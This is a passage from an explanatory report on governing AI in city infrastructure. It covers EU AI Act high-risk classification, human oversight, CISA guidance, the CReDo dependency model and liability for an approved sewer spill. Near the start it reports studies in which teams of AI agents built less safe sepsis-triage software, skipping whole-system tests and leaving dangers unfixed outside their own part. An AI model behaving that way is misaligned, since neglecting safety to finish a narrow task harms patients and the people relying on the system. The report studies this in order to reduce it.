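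*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examines why a team of AI agents may act less safely than one agent using the same model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch nearly all cases and keep costs low, but the researchers had made it impossible to do both.

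With Claude Mythos Preview, software built by a manager agent and eight programmer agents caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than software built by a single agent. The gap was about one to five points with two less capable models. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete system and less likely to fix a danger they found outside their own part. These differences accounted for most of the gap in this task, but less of the gap in a second task, a news recommender.

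Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent the safety lead, with the power to change any part, and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. This supports giving one duty officer authority over all the systems, because in a group call between three control rooms, each might wait for another to act.

Paliskara and colleagues compared separate agents for each user with a single coordinator for everyone. When users shared a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator. But good shared rules can work better than central control. In a simulated clinic, where agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar, clear instructions raised the team's success rate from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the coordinator.

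Both studies tested language models in simulations, without physical equipment. Srinivasan and colleagues used only Claude models, on software and consulting tasks. Many city controllers are conventional optimisers. These won't ignore a problem for the reasons a language model does, but they may still miss it because each optimises only its own objective.

### CReDo: joining the maps of different operators

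Agencies can exchange useful notices only if they know how their equipment is connected, and some connections are easy to overlook. Digital Twin Hub's *CReDo Benefits report* points out that substations power telephone exchanges, and that some substations rely on telephone lines because they have no mobile signal. A flood at either site can therefore affect the other.

The UK's Climate Resilience Demonstrator, CReDo, maps such dependencies. Digital Twin Hub's *CReDo report 1* describes the project's first phase, which combined flood simulations with data from Anglian Water, the telecoms company BT and the electricity company UK Power Networks. The software represents each asset as a point and each supply as an arrow. It marks flooded assets as failed, then follows the arrows to find what else would fail.

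According to the National Digital Twin programme's *CReDo Technical Report 4* (2022), this worked on a small model of part of a UK town and ran fast enough to suggest it would work on realistic networks. But the data didn't reliably show where supplies began, so the software marked everything downstream of a flooded asset as lost. A pumping station with two power supplies would count as lost even if only one flooded. The model also ignored capacity, so it could miss a substation overloading when it takes over another's load. *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (2026) similarly warns that models based only on connections can mislead.

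The first phase was also meant to help operators decide what to repair first, but the team lacked the data to rank the options. Ranking assets by the number of households they serve would be simple, but it would undervalue a hospital.

CReDo has since added extreme heat and is developing models of partial failure. DAFNI, the research facility that hosts CReDo, reports in *CReDO+* that an operator can learn that a failure began in another company's network without seeing that company's assets. This answers part of the security objection to sharing data. CReDo still has no live data, so it can be used for planning but not to warn a control room during a storm. *Unlocking climate resilience through connected Digital Twins* projects £4.4 billion in benefits by 2080, but the forecast comes from Connected Places Catapult, which leads the project. CReDo has not yet been shown to prevent outages.

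### Does coordination create a single point of failure?

If a central coordinator fails, every system that depends on it is affected at once. Even if it works 99.9% of the time, it is unavailable for almost nine hours a year. Those hours may well coincide with an emergency, because a blackout or flood can also cut the coordinator's power and communications. Staff at the centre can also become overloaded, as Waymo's remote staff did. An attacker who gained control of the centre could pause every system in the city.

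This is a good argument against a central computer that sends all the commands, but a weaker one against having the systems share notices. At the junction, either system could use the full 20% of spare capacity when the notice board shows that the other is using none. If the board fails, both return to their fixed caps of 10%. The city loses some flexibility during the failure, but their combined effect stays within what the street can handle.

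The same approach works for clearance. If the grid controller can't reach the coordinator, it should still be able to cut the loads the agencies have agreed are safe to cut, but not power to the signals. The pause command should only be able to switch systems to their local fallback, and pausing several at once should require a second person. Each control room also needs a direct telephone line to the others, with its own backup power.

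## What does the law require, and who answers for harm?

The law leaves most of the safeguards described so far to the organisations that run the equipment. From 2 December 2027 the European Union will require human oversight of some infrastructure AI, but the rules mostly do not cover sewers and flood barriers. The United States and its allies have published detailed but non-binding advice. If an approved action causes harm, the people affected will usually claim against the utility or city that carried it out. Its contracts and records will largely determine how much it can recover from its suppliers.

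### When infrastructure AI is high-risk in the EU

Most of the duties in the EU's 2024 AI Act apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Point 2 of the Act's Annex III covers AI meant as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. DATUREX's *Recital 55*, a copy of part of the Act's preamble, explains that these systems are covered because their failure may endanger life and health on a large scale.

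Sewers and flood defences are not on that list. As worded, point 2 does not cover a controller for Gothenburg's sewers or Venice's barrier unless it also affects something on the list, such as drinking water. The Maeslant barrier's program is probably outside the Act altogether, because the preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure may endanger them. An AI that shuts a valve when pressure gets too high meets the first condition. A pump scheduler sold to save electricity could meet the second if a bad schedule would leave a hospital without water.

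The same amendments added Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b), which apply to infrastructure as well as to products. Under Article 6(1a), AI is not a safety component if people use it solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Article 6(1b) overrides this exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

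*Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, from the European transport partnership ERTICO, describes optimisation systems as excluded. That is right for a dashboard that ranks junctions by delay, but probably wrong for software that could block the road outside a fire station. Because the supplier determines the intended purpose, writing "optimisation only" in the manual may close the first route to high-risk status, but it doesn't close the second.

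The law may have a gap for damage to property. The definition of a safety component includes failures that endanger property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. If the worst an optimiser can do is burst a water main and flood empty cellars, its supplier could argue that the exclusion applies and that nothing overrides it. A court might answer that software which can burst a main was never "non-safety related".

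### Which tools the Commission would cover

The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, two months before the amendments took effect. The guidelines were still a draft in September, and the Commission appears not to have adopted them since. In *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), Jones Day expects a final version before December 2027. That version won't bind the courts, but Jones Day thinks authorities will probably use it as a benchmark.

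The table gives examples from the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a help page for the Act.

| What the AI does | High-risk? | Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
| Analyses traffic flow without changing signals | No | It only provides insights |
| Measures pressure in drinking water pipes | Yes | It is a safety component |
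| Predicts sewer overflows that affect drinking water | Yes | It is a safety component |
| Predicts maintenance needs of gas pipelines | No | Separate safety systems keep working |
| Forecasts electricity demand | No | Other systems handle safety |
| Warns grid staff of a likely outage | No | Staff decide, and a false warning causes no outage |
| Detects grid anomalies to support decisions on load or shutdown | Yes | It supports critical functions |
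| Detects grid anomalies for an operator to check | No | It only informs a decision |

By these examples, Google's Green Light is probably not high-risk, because engineers decide whether to apply its timings, but it probably would be if it changed the signals itself. A tool that explains grid alarms, such as aLLarMa, could match either of the last two rows, and a supplier would naturally choose the description that avoids the duties.

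The Commission's reasoning about outage warnings is weak. It covers false alarms but not outages the tool misses, and operators who rely on warnings may stop looking for problems themselves. In the air traffic simulation described earlier, people whose highlighting failed missed more conflicts than people who had never had it. The reasoning also seems to conflict with another part of the draft. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, yet the Commission excludes the warning tool partly because a person acts on its output.

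The draft may also be narrower than the amended law. For example, it excludes a forecast of grid imbalances because the link to harm is not direct, although the Commission accepts that a malfunction could disrupt the electricity supply. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that the draft requires a safety component to protect the infrastructure directly. The word "directly" comes from the Act's preamble and does not appear in Article 6(1b). A utility that relies on this example to skip the high-risk duties is taking a legal risk until the Commission or a court settles the point.

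Another condition in the draft could matter more than all of these. McCann FitzGerald report that AI is high-risk under point 2 only if the organisation using it is a designated "critical entity". National governments designate these entities under the European Union's *Resilience of Critical Entities Directive* (2022). *EU AI Act Annex III Draft Guidelines* (2026), from the compliance software company Modulos, said in May that many utilities had not yet been designated. Two neighbouring waterworks could therefore run identical software under different rules. The directive also excludes public bodies for which traffic management is a non-essential part of their work. This may include many city governments, so their traffic lights could fall outside the rules even though AI-controlled lights are one of the Commission's examples.

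A court could reject this condition. The Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the directive, and that definition covers any equipment necessary for an essential service, whoever runs it.

Designated organisations don't have to tell suppliers about their status, which some will want to keep from attackers. McCann FitzGerald note that these organisations can instead require compliance with the high-risk rules in their purchasing documents. Other utilities can do the same, so they wouldn't have to predict how a court will read the definition.

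### What the Act requires of human oversight

Article 14 requires suppliers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Under Article 26, the organisation using the AI must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

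Neither article requires a person to approve each action, so software that acts within limits while staff stand by to stop it could comply. That is sensible, because a late approval at a flood gate can do a lot of harm. The articles also set no minimum catch rate. An approver with 2.4 minutes per proposal might formally count as oversight, unless a regulator reads the word "effectively" strictly and asks for test results.

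Under the Act, biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that may need assessment by an independent body, so suppliers of infrastructure AI assess their own systems. They also have few official standards to follow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Those bodies have published one harmonised standard, on quality management, so a supplier can't yet cite one for the design of an approval screen.

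These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union moved them to 2 December 2027 because the standards and national authorities weren't ready. For AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, they start on 2 August 2028.

Many systems will have longer to comply, because the duties apply to systems already in use on the start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private water company that installs a controller in November 2027 could run it for 15 years without complying. According to the preamble, the supplier could also go on selling copies of the same design. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A utility that follows the usual advice may retrain its model every year, so it could lose this exemption if retraining counts as a significant design change.

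### What residents can't ask for

If a public agency uses high-risk AI to help decide on someone's welfare benefit, Article 86 lets that person ask what part the AI played. Article 27 requires the agency to assess the effects on fundamental rights before it starts using the AI. Both articles exclude the infrastructure systems covered by point 2 of Annex III, so a family whose street loses power first in a shortage has no right under the Act to know why. The family can't look the system up in the EU's public database either, because infrastructure systems go on national registers. The July 2026 amendments simplified the impact assessment but didn't extend it to infrastructure.

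Butt and colleagues, who proposed the AgentGov-SC framework, object to this gap. The main argument for the exclusions is that other laws already cover infrastructure. For example, EU Reporter's *New guidelines to enhance the resilience of critical infrastructure in the EU* explains that critical entities must take technical, security and organisational measures to keep their services running. Another argument is that a pump schedule is not a decision about a particular person, so a personal explanation would often make little sense. Detailed explanations could also help attackers.

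These arguments are fairly strong for Article 86 but weak for Article 27. Resilience law mainly concerns whether the service continues, and much less who loses it first. An impact assessment would identify which groups the system is likely to affect, so it could show, before the system is switched on, that software for managing power cuts puts rural areas last. A utility can do one voluntarily, and it would cost little compared with the safety tests.

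Other EU laws fill only part of the gap:

- Data protection law applies when a system uses personal data, such as household meter readings or camera images. A water level in a tunnel is not personal data. The law also restricts decisions that significantly affect someone and that software makes entirely by itself, so adding a genuine human approver can take a decision outside that rule.
- NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, requires operators in sectors such as energy and water to manage security risks, including those from suppliers, and to report serious incidents. A bad recommendation from software that works as designed probably doesn't count as an incident, and the directive gives residents no right to an explanation.
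- Environmental information law lets people request records from public authorities, for instance about sewage spills. Authorities can refuse on grounds of public security, but for sewers this may be the most useful right that residents have.

### Advice and rules outside the EU

The most specific official advice on AI in control systems is the joint guidance that CISA and its partner agencies published in December 2025, which is voluntary. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether it suits the task, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and safe ways to fail.

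On the second principle, CISA and its partners advise operators to check first whether an established technology would do the job. In their hypothetical example, an operator sets targets before buying software that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. Setting targets is useful because it gives the operator a reason to switch the AI off if it misses them.

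CISA and its partners advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. They warn that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before staff notice. But they don't ask for a person to approve every command. Where AI updates the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state to prompt a person to step in. A sewer controller that works within fixed limits and calls an operator when the water passes a certain level would fit this advice.

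The agencies are firmer about large language models. They write that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can produce plausible but false information. The Chinese drainage agents described earlier are hard to reconcile with this advice, since a wrong pump setting can flood a street. They would fit better if a simpler controller enforced the water-level limits. A language model that only explains alarms leaves the decision to an operator, but CISA and its partners warn that false information can also lead operators to make unsafe decisions.

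The agencies also state that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. They want operators to define the roles of everyone involved, partly to avoid confusion over liability after an accident. They recommend an inventory of all AI components and an incident plan that covers how to bypass or replace each one. The guidance is voluntary, but a court may treat it as evidence of what a careful utility would have done.

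Binding US rules are older and mostly regulate functions rather than technologies. NERC's mandatory reliability standards for the North American grid require certified operators in transmission control rooms, checks on the quality of live data, and the kind of alarm-failure alert that FirstEnergy's operators lacked in 2003. A grid company that uses AI must still meet these requirements. But the standards cover only the high-voltage grid, so they don't apply to a city that wants AI to run its traffic lights or sewers.

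Montana is one of the few states with a law on AI-controlled infrastructure. Its Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly limits government restrictions on computing, but it also requires anyone who deploys AI to control a critical facility, wholly or partly, to write a risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The law doesn't require a person to approve the AI's actions, so a utility could comply and still let the AI act alone.

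Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It is also voluntary and covers AI agents in general. CISA and its partners start by limiting AI control, whereas Singapore's framework is written for agents that already take actions. It recommends that organisations limit the agents' tools and access in advance, decide which actions need human approval, such as irreversible ones, and check that this oversight works in practice. A utility could sensibly use the US-led guidance to decide what the AI may control and Singapore's framework to design the approval step.

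### Who answers for one approved action

The invented storage tunnel with worn pumps is a good test of responsibility because everyone involved contributed to the harm. The screen showed that the operator had 100 minutes to approve early pumping. The operator used all of it, and 3,600 m³ of sewage spilled. Suppose the sewage flooded 40 homes and caused €50,000 of damage to each, or €2 million in total.

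| Party | Contribution to the spill | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Designed software that never compared the stated pump capacity with measured flow | Design documents, warnings to customers |
| Integrator | Installed the system without connecting the flow meter | Acceptance tests, configuration history |
| Utility | Measured the wear but didn't update the twin | Maintenance and validation records |
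| Approver | Waited because the screen showed enough time | The screen as it looked then, time of approval, workload |
| City | Cut the budget for yearly checks of the twin | Budget decisions, correspondence with the utility |

The residents would probably sue the utility or the city, because they know who runs the sewers and may never have heard of the supplier. National law would govern the claim, and the rules on suing public bodies vary widely. The approver is unlikely to pay, since employers in most legal systems are liable for mistakes that staff make at work. The approver could still face discipline or public blame, even though the other four had more chance to prevent the spill.

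Residents may also be able to claim from the supplier. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A person who suffers harm must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the supplier was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

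The supplier would argue that its software worked correctly and that someone gave it the wrong pump capacity. The residents could reply that all pumps wear out, so safe software should compare the stated capacity with measured flow. The residents' argument seems better, but a clear warning in the manual could weaken it.

The directive covers injury and damage to private property, but not damage to property used only for business. A family could claim for a ruined kitchen, but a shop couldn't claim for its stock and the utility couldn't claim for its own pumps. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Claims against the utility for poor oversight therefore still depend on national law.

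The utility can try to recover its costs from the supplier and the integrator, but contracts often limit how much it can recover. Suppose a court decides that the supplier should bear half of the €2 million, but the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fee of €200,000. The utility and its other partners would then have to cover €1.8 million instead of €1 million. The cap would not affect residents who sue the supplier directly, because the directive doesn't let a supplier limit its liability to injured people by contract.

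A company can also take on the supplier's duties under Article 25 of the AI Act if it turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. An integrator that builds a grid controller on a general-purpose chatbot could take on these duties. Once the high-risk rules apply to infrastructure in December 2027, the original supplier will have to provide documentation, information on known failure modes and technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk use. Many suppliers will probably rule it out, so the integrator should read the terms before starting the design.

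Several contract terms would have helped in the tunnel case, some of which CISA and its partners also recommend:

- The contract names who keeps physical values such as pump capacity up to date, and how often. Nobody clearly had this job in the example.
- The supplier tells the utility as soon as it finds signs that the AI can give bad advice, even if no customer has reported harm.
- The supplier lists the software components and models in the product, and states where the models run and whether it trains them on the utility's data.
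- The liability cap reflects the damage a failure could cause, and the supplier has insurance to cover it.
- The utility owns its logs and can read them without the supplier's software, and the supplier has to help with investigations after the contract ends.

The approval record should include the data the approver saw, the versions of the model and the twin, and the time available. Without these, an investigator could prove that the operator waited 100 minutes, but not that the information on the screen had indicated that this wait was allowed.

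The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short to cover liability claims. Under the Product Liability Directive, people have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and generally no more than ten years after the product went on sale. A utility that deletes its logs after six months could lose the evidence it needs to defend its staff or to make the supplier pay its share. It would be safer to keep the full record of every approved action for ten years, though routine sensor logs could be deleted sooner.
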